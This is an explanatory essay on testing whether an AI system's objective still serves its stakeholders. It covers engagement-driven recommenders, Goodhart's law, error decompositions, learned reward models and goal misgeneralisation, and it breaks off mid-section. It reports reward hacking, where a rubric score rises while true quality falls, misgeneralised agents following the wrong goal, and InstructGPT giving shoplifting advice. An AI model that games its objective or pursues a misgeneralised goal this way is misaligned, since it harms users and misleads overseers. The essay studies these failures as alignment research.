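# Checking Whether an AI System's Objective Still Reflects What Its Stakeholders Need

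## What it means to check an objective against people's needs

Many AI systems maximise a number their engineers chose. A social media feed ranks posts by how likely the user is to click or reply, and a video service ranks titles by how long the viewer will probably watch. The number stands in for something harder to measure, such as whether the service benefits people. Checking the objective means finding out whether the number still reflects that. This differs from checking whether the system scores well, because a system can score well while its users become worse off.

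Twitter (now X) ranked tweets with an algorithm that predicted several kinds of engagement, such as retweets, replies and lingering on a tweet. The company's own randomised experiments showed that the algorithm met its target, because people spent more time on the platform with it than with a plain newest-first feed. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked 806 users about the tweets. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed, and the user rated both sets shuffled together. Compared with the newest-first tweets, the algorithm's tweets left users feeling worse about their political opponents by 0.17 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of the answers), and users wanted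 its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations.

These effects are small and do not show that Twitter made its users worse off overall. Across all tweets, users slightly preferred the algorithm's picks (by 0.06), which made them happier as well as angrier. The survey also recorded people's reactions at only a single moment. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which Milli and colleagues cite, found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on polarisation over two weeks to three months. The finding is therefore only that the system met its target and, on politics, gave people more of what they said they did not want. A later experiment suggests that users need not have lost much under a different target. Northwestern University (2026) reports that demoting the heaviest posters and likely toxic posts reduced users' exposure to toxic content while they continued to enjoy the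 platform.

Checking any such system means asking whether its objective is still right and whom it is right for, since people who never use Twitter also live with its effects on politics.

### The terms, in one video recommender

In an invented example, a video service uses a recommender to fill each viewer's home screen. The engineers built it to maximise expected minutes watched, which is the explicit *objective*, M. The *intended goal*, G, is what M is meant to capture, here the wellbeing of everyone the service affects. Nobody has fully written G down, and probably nobody could.

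A *proxy metric* is a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. Examples include minutes watched, clicks and satisfaction survey scores. The service may track a dozen proxy metrics on a dashboard without maximising any of them. In this example, minutes watched is both a proxy metric and the objective, because the engineers built the system to maximise it.

A *stakeholder* is anyone whose life the system affects, whether or not they use it. The recommender's stakeholders include the viewer, the partner kept awake by the screen, and the film-maker whose work it never recommends.

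Let π be a way of choosing titles, M(π) its score on the recommender's objective, and G(π) how well it serves the stakeholders, which no one can compute. The recommender searches for the π with the highest M(π). Checking the objective means asking whether, among the options the recommender can reach, a higher M still tends to bring a higher G. The search can also fall short of the highest M, which is a separate problem that needs a different fix.

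### A feedback loop with four tasks

The most direct statement of the problem comes from design research. van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024), in *Positive AI*, borrow from cybernetics, the study of how systems steer themselves by feedback. A cybernetic system senses its surroundings, compares what it senses with a goal, acts, and senses again. On this view the "AI system" takes in a good deal more than an algorithm. It includes the interface, the company's internal targets and the habits of the users, all of which feed back into one another. Designing such a system for wellbeing then involves four tasks:

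1. Model wellbeing in its context. For Netflix, that means working out which parts of wellbeing the service touches, and how to tell its influence apart from everything else in a viewer's life.
2. Assess wellbeing, by turning what people report about their experience into measures that can guide the system.
3. Intervene. A designer can alter the ranking, but also switch off autoplay, give the board a measure other than growth when it buys content, or set up a watch club outside the platform altogether.
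4. Stay aligned with the goal. This covers trade-offs, such as the one between autonomy and social connection on Reddit, and the awkward fact that wellbeing changes far more slowly than software does.

The fourth task has two parts. One is algorithmic optimisation, which means getting closer to the current goal. The other is checking the goal itself, and the paper's question for this is: "is the wellbeing objective still aligned to needs and desires of all relevant stakeholders?" A system can do the first without the second. For example, a thermostat can hold a room at 19 degrees all winter, but it can't detect that the new tenant is a newborn baby who needs the room warmer, so someone has to check whether the setting is still right.

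*Positive AI* covers this second job in much less detail than the first. The question appears in a diagram caption, but the paper's overview of challenges has no entry for scrutinizing the objective. It lists trade-offs and mismatched speeds under the fourth task. The paper calls for designers to keep reassessing their models with stakeholders but doesn't give a procedure for doing so.

Three of the same authors partly developed one in *Developing and evaluating a design method for positive artificial intelligence* (van der Maden, Lomas and Hekkert, 2024). The paper organises the tasks into five phases, the last of which restarts the cycle. In that phase, the designer asks whether the interventions met their goals, whether the model of wellbeing needs updating, and whether the earlier rounds left out an important perspective.

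Their fictional streaming platform shows why the restart matters. Its designers suppose that custom playlists give viewers a sense of control, so they score playlists for breadth of topics, variety of creators and organisation. The score is a reasonable first guess, but a platform could raise it by generating elaborate playlists for viewers, which would not increase their sense of control. The designers would find this out only by going back to the viewers.

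The evidence for the method is still limited and doesn't include a test of whether a deployed system improves people's lives. Three design students used the method to produce prototypes for dating, eating and music apps, and experts rated the prototypes moderately high for feasibility, desirability and the plausibility of the promised benefits.

### What "wellbeing" could mean

If G is wellbeing, the check depends on what wellbeing is, which philosophers have not settled. The AI Safety Book, a textbook, gives the three usual accounts: satisfied preferences, a balance of pleasure over pain, or a collection of objective goods such as health, relationships and knowledge.

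The pleasure reading (hedonism) has the longest history. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by how long it lasts and how intense it is. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* recounts it, the machine would give you a lifetime of the experiences you value most while you lay plugged in. Many people would refuse, apparently because they want to do things, not just feel as if they had.

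Desire theories handle that case well, since a person in the machine never writes the novel she wanted to write. They also suit economists, who can infer preferences from choices. They work less well for desires that do a person no good. Objective-list theories avoid this problem by naming goods that benefit people whatever they want, and some theorists justify including an item on the list because it meets a basic need. Critics call the approach élitist because it implies that something can be good for people who neither enjoy it nor want it. Hybrid theories avoid this implication by counting the goods on the list only when the person also enjoys or wants them.

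*Positive AI* contrasts hedonic wellbeing, which it treats as momentary pleasure, with eudaimonic wellbeing, which concerns growth, purpose and living well over the long run. Watching "just one more episode" feels good at midnight, but the viewer regrets it in the next morning's meeting. This example mixes the difference between pleasure and growth or purpose with the difference between the short and long term. A tired and miserable morning is itself unpleasant, so a hedonist who adds up pleasure over a whole life would also count the extra episode as a mistake. The recommender in this case fails to account for later effects, which is a fault under any of the three theories.

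A practical check can settle many cases without choosing among these theories. The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* argues that people broadly agree on much of what makes a life go well, including supportive relationships, meaningful work and a sense of growth, even though no definition is generally accepted. If a service is wrecking its viewers' sleep and friendships, it is probably bad for them under all three theories. The theories differ when people want something that is bad for them, which is common with recommenders.

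### Wants and needs

A want is something a person desires, while a need, as used here, is something whose lack makes their life worse, whether or not they desire it. *Positive AI* combines "needs and desires" in a single question, as though one check would cover both.

Derek Parfit's case of the addictive drug shows that satisfying people's desires can be very different from meeting their needs. The drug is free and always available. It gives no pleasure, but it creates a strong desire for itself every morning, and going without it hurts. If a life goes better the more desires it satisfies, then taking up the drug is an improvement, which hardly anyone believes. A recommender that made people crave the next episode every night, and then supplied it, would also score well if its objective counted satisfied desires.

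The encyclopedia's orphan monk, by contrast, doesn't know what he is turning down. He has lived in a monastery since early childhood, and he chooses to stay when he is offered work outside as a cook or a gardener. His choice is sincere, but it may still be the wrong one for him. A viewer whose home screen has only ever shown crime dramas has a milder version of the same problem.

One response is to count only the desires a person would have if fully informed. This helps with the case of the monk, but nobody can observe such desires directly. It also leaves odd cases unresolved, such as John Rawls's brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count blades of grass.

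"Aligned with stakeholders" can therefore mean several things. For the invented video service, they come out as follows.

| Reading of "aligned" | What the check would look at | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| With what people do | Clicks, minutes watched | Habit and impulse count as approval |
| With what people say they want | Surveys, "show me less" buttons | People may not know the alternatives, or may want things that hurt others |
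| With what they would want if informed | Choices after trying the alternatives | Someone has to guess at the rest |
| With what is good for them | Sleep, relationships, health | Someone else may end up defining their good |

The gap between what people do and what they say is the easiest to study. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models users whose choices in the moment conflict with what they actually want, and a platform that adjusts its content to raise engagement. In the model, some changes that raise engagement make users happier and others make them less happy, so a rise in engagement does not by itself show whether users are happier.

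Ranking a feed by what its users say they want can leave other stakeholders no better off. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets according to what the user said they wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it removed tweets by the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level, and the people under attack are stakeholders too. A platform with more tweets to choose from might do better, since the pool was small and engagement had selected about half of it.

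Moving to needs brings a different risk, paternalism. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "consented guidance", where users authorise a system to hold them to their own higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", where someone else defines or enforces those goals. Stopping a service at eleven o'clock is consented guidance if the viewer asked for it, but it is imposition if a product team decided he should be asleep, even if the team is right about his sleep. According to the Stanford entry, a theory of wellbeing has no direct moral implications, so one can believe that some things are good for people regardless of their wishes and still oppose any interference with their choices. If M works against viewers' needs, that is a reason to change M, but it does not settle how far the new objective may override what viewers ask for.

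### Why aim at wellbeing, and why not as one number

Laukkonen and colleagues argue that patching harms as they appear deals with one problem at a time, sometimes only after the damage is done, and leaves a system that is merely "not-unsafe". Their objection applies to a company that responds to these difficulties by keeping engagement as its objective and patching the harms. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) adds that AI scales whatever objective its builders give it, so a narrow proxy for welfare does more damage in an AI system than it did in a spreadsheet.

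van der Maden and colleagues make the positive case. Psychologists have been measuring wellbeing for decades, which gives engineers something to work with. The concept is also broad enough to take in many of the concerns that people raise about AI separately. They cite Sam Harris's stronger claim that fairness, transparency and accountability matter only in so far as they contribute to wellbeing, but the case does not need it. A designer who thinks fairness matters in its own right can still accept that minutes watched is a bad stand-in for how people's lives are going.

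According to the paper, one obstacle is that companies do not know whether putting wellbeing ahead of profit would pay. Another is that research into their own products may turn up embarrassing findings. Reducing wellbeing to a single metric also seems "impossible (and ill-advised)", according to the paper. The parts of wellbeing compete, so a feature that brings people together can also leave them less free to do something else. Because the connections between the parts are poorly understood, optimizing hard for one can even undermine that same part over time.

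The warning against a single metric is hard to follow in a recommender, because it has to rank one title above another. If it takes in six wellbeing measures, it must trade them off, usually through a weighted sum, which is again a single metric. Whoever sets the weights decides how much loneliness counts the same as an hour of lost sleep. The warning makes more sense if the wellbeing measures stay out of the ranking and go to the people who decide what M should be. They could read the measures side by side and change M when one of them falls. *Positive AI* comes close to this view when it calls wellbeing a "multidimensional guide for value-based decisions", but it also recommends wellbeing as an optimisation objective for AI systems and doesn't fully reconcile the two.

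## Telling an optimisation error from a wrong objective

Suppose the invented video service also tracks its viewers' sleep and satisfaction, and both get worse. Minutes watched may be the wrong objective, or the recommender may just be bad at finding titles people will watch, so that they spend their evenings scrolling. A stronger recommender would stop the scrolling, but it would keep viewers up even later if the objective is wrong. The engineers therefore need to know which fault they have before they repair anything.

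### Three ways to fall short of an objective

Statistical learning theory has a standard way of breaking down how far a trained model falls short of its objective. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, apply it to machine learning in general. They write the objective as a loss, L, which training pushes down. Lowering L is the same as raising M. L averages over all the cases the system will meet in use, which nobody has in advance, so training works from a finite sample. The breakdown compares four models:

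- f\*, the function with the lowest L of any function at all
- f_class, the best model that the chosen design can represent
- f_data, the model of that design that does best on the training data
- f, the model that training actually delivers

The total shortfall, or *excess risk*, is then a sum of three gaps:

L(f) − L(f\*) = [L(f) − L(f_data)] + [L(f_data) − L(f_class)] + [L(f_class) − L(f\*)]

The gap between f_class and f\* is the *approximation error*, which comes from the limits of the design. A recommender that stores one fixed taste per viewer cannot represent someone who likes documentaries on weekdays and cartoons with her children on Saturdays, no matter how much data it has.

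The gap between f_data and f_class is the *estimation error*, which comes from learning on a sample. A recommender trained mostly on December's viewing will overrate Christmas films in March.

The gap between f and f_data is the *optimisation error* in the narrow statistical sense. It arises because training stops, often deliberately, before it finds the best settings for the data. This error can be negative, although Maier and colleagues state that none of the three errors can be. The model f_data is the best one on the training sample, but a model whose training stopped early can do better on new cases, which is a common reason for stopping early.

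Together, the three make up the optimisation error in the broad sense, which is how far a system falls short of its objective. Maier and colleagues argue that every realistic system has some of each.

### Why removing all three is not enough

If the video service had unlimited data, a model that could represent anything, and perfect training, all three errors would vanish and it would have the recommender that produces the most minutes watched. The sum does not include G, so it does not limit how badly this recommender might serve people. Maier and colleagues make the same argument when they assume perfect optimisation and point out that a bound on the excess risk does not carry over to G. They consider a mismatch between M and G inevitable, because human preferences are vague and depend on context, whereas a learning algorithm needs an explicit function.

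An inevitable mismatch can still be harmless. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give the simplest case, where M = aG + b and a > 0. M and G then have different values but rank every option identically, so whatever maximises M also maximises G. They count an objective as defective only if at least one of the options that maximise it is unacceptable by the human standard. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, use nearly the same test, calling a reward function misspecified if at least one of its optimal policies violates the user's expectations. Both tests concern the options M ranks highest, so an objective that resembles G on average can still fail them.

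Sienicki and Sienicki also show when a small mismatch between M and G leads to only a small loss. Suppose M and G are on a common scale and never differ by more than ε on any available option. Let g\* be the best option by G and m\* the best by M. Then G(g\*) ≤ M(g\*) + ε ≤ M(m\*) + ε ≤ G(m\*) + 2ε, so the option chosen by M scores at most 2ε below the best option on G. This guarantee requires the ε bound to hold for every available option. If a team has compared M with people's judgements only on the home screens the service usually shows, it has not established the bound for the unusual ones that a stronger recommender might find.

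### Measuring the shortfall in the goal

The useful breakdown for stakeholders is therefore one written in G. With g\* and m\* as above and f the deployed system, all drawn from the same set of possible systems,

G(g\*) − G(f) = [G(g\*) − G(m\*)] + [G(m\*) − G(f)]

The bracket comparing g\* with m\* is the loss from misspecification, which people would suffer even if the system achieved its objective perfectly. The bracket comparing m\* with f is the loss from imperfect optimisation. Two invented services show how differently these losses can combine.

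| | G(g\*) | G(m\*) | G(f) | Cost of misspecification | Cost of imperfect optimisation | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service A | 10 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Service B | 10 | 4 | 6 | 6 | −2 | 4 |

At service A, perfecting the optimisation would recover four of the five lost points. At service B, it would lose another two points, because the deployed system already serves people better than the perfect optimiser, m\*, would. B has the smaller total shortfall, so the total can't be used to tell which service needs a new objective. The loss from imperfect optimisation can be negative, because m\* is best only as measured by M, but the loss from misspecification can't be, because g\* is by definition the best system for people.

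Machine translation provides a real example of service B. A neural translation system assigns a probability to each possible output, and in principle it should return the most probable one. There are too many outputs to try them all, so most systems use beam search, which builds a translation piece by piece and keeps only a few of the most probable partial versions. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) presents a procedure that always finds the most probable output, though too slowly for everyday use, and tests it on 2,169 sentences translated from English to German. Here M is the probability, and BLEU, a score for overlap with a human translation, stands in for G.

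| Search method | Sentences where it missed the maximum | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (keeps one version) | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search (keeps ten) | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For over half the sentences, the translation model gave its highest probability to an empty string. Each added word lowers the total probability, and the model had a strong bias towards short outputs. The system was usable only because its poor search missed these empty outputs. A stronger model that the same group had entered in a 2018 competition still gave the empty translation the top score for 25.8% of sentences.

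The move from greedy search to beam search looks like service A, since better optimisation raised BLEU by a point. Anyone who compared only those two methods would have concluded that they should improve the search.

### Running the diagnosis

Nobody can compute G(g\*) or G(m\*) for a wellbeing objective, so a team cannot fill in the table for a real service. But it can learn whether G rises or falls as optimisation gets stronger, and where M's ranking differs from people's own.

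A team can **strengthen the optimisation** by training for longer, using a larger model, or sampling more candidates and delivering the one with the highest M. In the invented example, the video service could randomly assign viewers to three groups and let its recommender choose from 10 candidate titles for the first group, 100 for the second and 1,000 for the third. If minutes watched and wellbeing both rise with the number of candidates, the recommender has been too weak. If minutes rise while wellbeing stalls or falls, the objective is suspect. If minutes barely move, the test is inconclusive because the optimisation did not get much stronger. This can happen even with much more computation. Stahlberg and Byrne's beam search ran ten times slower when it kept 100 versions instead of ten, yet it still missed the maximum for 53.6% of sentences.

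The test needs to compare M and G at several strengths of optimisation, including the one planned for the service. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), researchers trained language models against a scoring rubric and tracked a separate "gold" score. On medical questions both scores rose until about training step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600 it had dropped below that level, while the rubric score had climbed to 72%. A team that checked only at step 200 would have diagnosed an optimisation error and carried on training. This late reversal is the familiar form of Goodhart's law (the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal under optimisation). *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes other patterns, including an immediate decline and a decline followed by improvement, so an early dip in G does not permanently rule out M. *Engineering Reliable Coding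 Agents* (2026) recommends optimising against the proxy and then measuring its relationship to independent quality again, on the same reference cases.

The Twitter survey by Milli and colleagues can be read as a crude version of this test, because it compares a newest-first feed, which doesn't optimise for engagement, with a ranked feed that optimises heavily for it. Users' preference between the two reversed for political tweets, so the diagnosis depends on the kind of content, and a single average would have hidden the fault.

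*Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2022) describes the Optimization Verification test, which distinguishes an optimisation error from a wrong objective. The test compares the objective's scores for an output the system produced and another that people judge to be better. If the better output has the higher score, the objective ranked the pair correctly and the search failed to find the better one. Otherwise, the objective is at fault.

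Ng gives the example of a helicopter that learns to land with its engine off but lands more roughly than a human pilot. If the pilot's landing scores higher on the reward function, the learning algorithm needs improvement. If it scores the same or lower, the reward function has the trade-offs wrong, for instance between a smooth ride and an accurate landing spot. The pilot's landing only has to be better than the machine's, not perfect. Ng suggests repeating this test on many errors and counting how many come from each cause. If 95% come from the objective, even perfect optimisation would remove only about 5% of the errors.

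Suppose the video service's recommender shows a viewer a row of titles with an expected 41 minutes of watching, but she and her partner agree that a different row would have given them a better evening. If that row has an expected 48 minutes, the recommender failed to find it. If it has an expected 35, no improvement to the recommender will make it appear, because it scores lower on M.

Ng's test is better at showing that M is wrong than that it is right. If M scores the better output lower, M is wrong about that pair, provided people judged the pair correctly. If M scores it higher, M is right about that pair but might still be badly wrong about other outputs. In the translation experiment, a correct translation could outscore the beam search's output while an empty string outscored both. Ng's test would indicate a search error, but a perfect search would return the empty string. So it's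 worth repeating the judgements on the new outputs each time the optimisation gets stronger.

Stakeholders should judge a system's outcomes rather than its reward function, because they may misunderstand how the system works. Mechergui and Sreedharan describe a supervisor who wants a machine to press whichever of two switches leads to a safe state, but has the switches mixed up. She writes a reward that favours the wrong switch, and she would call it correct and reject any reward that worked. They use this example to prove that sometimes no reward function both satisfies the person who writes it and produces the outcome she wants. The supervisor can still judge the outcome, because she easily recognises the unsafe state when she sees it. A designer whose objective fails may need to understand the system better before she can write a better objective.

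**Faulty measurement of G.** A fall in measured wellbeing may be a fault in the measurement. The simplest check is whether it covers enough cases. *Better Call Reward* (2026) follows a legal-reasoning model whose training reward rose over three early checkpoints while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 0.500 to 0.333. That is 14 fewer correct answers, and chance could explain a fair part of the drop. A later comparison on 320 questions is much harder to attribute to chance, since 141 answers went from right to wrong over training and only four went from wrong to right.

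Other faults remain even with a large sample. A language model used as a judge may miss the same problems as the objective. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that results from real use avoid some of this, but they arrive slowly and only for work that someone allowed to go ahead. Outside events also affect wellbeing. Van der Maden and colleagues describe a teenager whose eating habits change, perhaps because of what Instagram shows him and perhaps because of a breakup. Random assignment helps because breakups should be about equally common in each group. Reading some of the cases also helps. BLEU is a rough measure of translation quality, but a reader can see that an empty translation is useless without a better metric.

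The remedies differ enough that a wrong diagnosis is expensive.

| What the team finds | Diagnosis | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| M and G rise together, and M scores people's preferred cases higher | Optimisation error | A more flexible model for approximation error, more representative data for estimation error, longer training or wider search for the narrow kind |
| M rises while G stalls or falls, and M scores people's preferred cases lower | Misspecification | Change M, and do not strengthen the optimisation in the meantime |
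| Measures of G contradict each other, or contradict a direct look at the cases | Faulty measurement | Repair the measure and repeat the test before touching M or the system |

When a service has both an optimisation error and a wrong objective, as A and B do, the order of repairs matters. If service B's team improves the recommender first, it will make people worse off until it changes M.

A new M needs the same test as the old one. When Stahlberg and Byrne forbade translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence, the outputs clustered at 30 to 50% of the source's length. Dividing the score by sentence length worked better. On the roughly half of the test set where they could run this comparison, exact search reached a BLEU of 36.4 under the new score, up from 27.2 under the old one. Beam search under the old score still did slightly better, at 37.0, so the change fixed the short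 translations but did not make the score a fully reliable guide to quality.

### Learned reward models

The diagnosis gets harder when the objective is itself the product of training. Developers of chatbots can't write down a formula for a good answer. In the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot then trains to score highly on the reward model. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), researchers fit this kind of proxy with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in score into a probability:

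P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r is the reward model's score. The probability is one half when the scores are equal and close to one when A scores much higher.

The reward model's own objective is to predict the raters' judgements, and it has its own approximation, estimation and narrow optimisation errors. Maier and colleagues point out that these leave a gap between the learned reward and what people prefer. Suppose the raters hardly ever saw a confident but wrong answer to a medical question. The reward model then has little data from which to learn to mark such answers down, so it scores them highly. This is an estimation error for the team that trains the reward model, but it is misspecification for the team that trains the chatbot, because that team uses the score as its objective. Their chatbot can mislead patients even if it achieves that objective perfectly.

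Both descriptions are correct, and the disagreement goes away once the teams say which system they mean. To choose a repair, the teams can have fresh raters judge the answers that the reward model scores highly but users complain about. If the raters dislike them too, the reward model has failed to learn the raters' preferences, and more comparisons should help, especially comparisons of the answers the chatbot now gives. If the raters like them as much as the reward model's scores imply, the problem is who the raters are or what the developers asked them, and more data of the same kind would only make the reward model fit the wrong objective more precisely.

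Even in the favourable case, more data has limited benefit. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining reward models on updated human feedback slows the decline in quality under heavy optimisation, but the gains shrink with each round.

Systems other than chatbots also have learned objectives. The probability in Stahlberg and Byrne's experiment came from a trained model, which is why *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review of the field, separates search errors, where the system misses the highest-scoring translation, from model errors, where a worse translation gets the higher score. The invented video recommender can't observe future minutes watched either, so it ranks titles by predicted minutes. If the prediction overrates thrillers, viewers see too many of them. Measured against actual minutes, this is an optimisation error, and the engineers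 can fix it without anyone reconsidering whether minutes are the right thing to maximise.

### When the objective is right and the system learns another

A system can also pursue the wrong goal even when its objective is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated 3D world that earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it often shares the world with an expert bot that knows the order, and it learns to follow the bot. When a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order took the expert's place, the agent followed it too, skilfully avoiding obstacles while collecting repeated penalties. The reward was correct throughout, but the goals of following the bot and visiting the spheres in order had produced the same behaviour in training.

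Shah and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. In a new setting, the system keeps the abilities it would need for the intended goal, but its behaviour fits some other goal. This differs from simply breaking down, as the agent did when the researchers flipped its view upside down: it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. The definition concerns only behaviour, so the system need not represent a goal internally.

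They distinguish three objectives to locate the fault. The *ideal objective* is what the designers have in mind, which corresponds to G. The *design objective*, M, is the one they use to build the system. The *revealed objective* is the one that best describes what the system does. A gap between the ideal and design objectives is *outer misalignment*, also called misspecification. A gap between the design and revealed objectives is *inner misalignment*, which includes goal misgeneralisation. Maier and colleagues use "inner misalignment" more loosely, for any difference between the trained model and the best possible one, even if the model is only slightly inaccurate.

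In the breakdown by G, goal misgeneralisation adds to the loss from imperfect optimisation, since a system that truly maximised M would behave well. It can look just like a wrong objective, because in both cases a competent system does something nobody wanted. To help tell them apart, a team can use the original objective, M, to score the cases that went badly in deployment. M stays high if the objective is wrong but falls if the goal has misgeneralised, as it did for the agent that followed the wrong bot.

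More training, the usual remedy for an optimisation error, does not correct a wrong objective if it uses the same situations. Another of Shah and colleagues' agents gained reward for collecting apples and lost reward when monsters caught it. It could pick up shields for protection. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. When given 200 steps, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included time without monsters, did not have this problem. Similarly, a language model was shown ten worked examples of arithmetic, each with exactly two unknown quantities to ask about. When given a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?"

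The remedy is training data in which the intended goal and its rivals lead to different behaviour, but designers have to think of those situations beforehand. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to schedule a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic and keeps booking restaurants during it, when she wants video calls. The objective "meet where she prefers" was right both before and during the pandemic, but the assistant had learned "meet in restaurants". They also suggest training several models that all fit the data and deferring to a human whenever the models disagree, although a system that needs unanimity may defer too often to be useful. They designed most of their cases to show the effect, and they say that these cases do not reveal how common it is.

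Sometimes the evidence needed for a diagnosis is missing. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model, to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspect that its training included few harmful requests, so the feedback fitted the goal "give an informative answer" as well as it fitted the intended one. That would be goal misgeneralisation, and training on more varied requests would help. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training. If the raters would have preferred the shoplifting advice, the objective was wrong, and their instructions needed rewriting. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters had been divided on such answers. Shah and colleagues leave the case open, and settling it would require the raters' actual judgements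 of answers to harmful requests.

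## Why a flawed objective can do more harm as optimisation gets stronger

An objective can pass a check and later fail the same check, even though nobody's needs have changed, because the check covers only the options the system was choosing at the time. A stronger system finds options with higher scores, and M may be a much worse guide to how well those options meet stakeholders' needs, as it was in Stahlberg and Byrne's translation system.

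Goodhart's law began as a 1975 remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Marilyn Strathern with popularising the usual wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Taken literally, this is too strong, because some flawed measures still work under heavy optimisation. Mathematical models give conditions under which a measure fails and some idea of how badly it can fail.

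### When the objective leaves something out

In an invented example, the viewers of a video service value enjoyable viewing (a) and sleep (b). Their utility is √a + √b, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. Time is limited, so a + b ≤ 10. The recommender's objective includes only enjoyable viewing.

| Stage | Viewing, a (the objective) | Sleep, b | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
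| Start | 2 | 5 | 3.65 |
| Spare time runs out | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| Viewing cuts into sleep | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| Objective at its maximum | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At the start, viewers use seven of their ten units, so the recommender can add three units of viewing without reducing their sleep. The objective and utility rise together, and a team that checked at this stage would rightly approve the objective. After (5, 5), every further unit of viewing replaces a unit of sleep. Utility falls slowly at first and then fast, and once viewing passes about 9.7, viewers are worse off than when they started. The objective rises steadily throughout, so a graph of minutes watched would not show that utility had begun to fall.

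Suppose the team adds sleep to the objective at the turning point, making it √a + √b. The recommender then stays at (5, 5), because no other split of ten units scores higher, and viewers avoid a loss of 1.31. The choice of formula matters, because under a + b both (5, 5) and (10, 0) score ten, so nothing keeps the recommender at (5, 5), the better split. Timing matters less in this example, because the square-root objective still brings the recommender back to (5, 5) if the team waits until (9, 1), provided people can recover the sleep they lost.

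Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this claim. In their model, people value several attributes of the world and want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. The system's objective includes only some of these attributes, and the system keeps raising it towards its maximum. They illustrate this with a recommender whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best outcome is therefore five of each, for a total of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero, a system that maximises the sum of revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that utility rises and then falls whichever two attributes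 the designers pick.

Two conditions guarantee that continued optimisation drives utility down:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can bring this about, if the value of a little more of an attribute, relative to the resources it uses, shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. For any level of utility, however low, optimisation ends below that level if the attribute's floor is low enough.

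In the invented service, if utility were a + b, viewers could swap sleep for viewing forever without losing utility, and the first condition would fail. If something such as a stopping time that viewers set for themselves kept sleep from falling below two units, the worst outcome would be (8, 2), where utility is still above its starting level. A firm lower limit on an attribute can therefore protect people even if the objective omits that attribute.

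The theorem describes where optimisation eventually leads but doesn't predict when the decline starts. It also assumes that the omitted attributes compete with the included ones for resources. A service with plenty of spare resources could keep improving people's lives for years while optimising an incomplete objective.

### Changing the objective along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the human replace the objective at regular intervals or switch the system off. This doesn't help by itself, because in the worst case the system destroys a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in an included one, and the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. They therefore assume the system is efficient, meaning it takes from the omitted attributes only what it needs to raise the included ones.

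With an efficient system, the human can choose attributes by their *sensitivity*, which is the utility gained from slightly more of an attribute divided by the resources this takes. An objective built from the J attributes with the highest sensitivity is guaranteed to raise utility within some distance of the current state, after which the human chooses again. At the invented service, viewing starts with a sensitivity of 0.35 and sleep with 0.22, so viewing alone is a good objective. The two sensitivities are equal at (5, 5), where the guarantee ends. By (9, 1), viewing has fallen to 0.17 and sleep has risen to 0.50, so sleep alone would be the better objective. The viewers' utility function hasn't changed, but the system has made sleep scarce.

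The guarantee holds only if the system moves slowly enough to stay within the safe region between updates, so how often a team should review an objective depends partly on how fast the system moves. The guarantee also requires the human to know which attributes matter most at the current state. That is easier than writing down G in full, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call community wellbeing "extremely challenging to measure", and a team that can't see wellbeing falling won't know when to add it to the objective.

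They also consider a system that holds every omitted attribute constant. Raising the objective then always raises utility, but designers would have to protect many things that nobody has written down. The strongest result combines this approach with regular updates, and shows that utility converges to its maximum if the human repeatedly lets the system trade only the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one.

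### When the objective is inaccurate

An objective can also cover everything people value but measure it with error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) writes the objective M as the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ, so M = G + ξ. It represents optimisation as drawing many options at random and keeping only the fraction α with the highest M. A smaller α means stronger optimisation.

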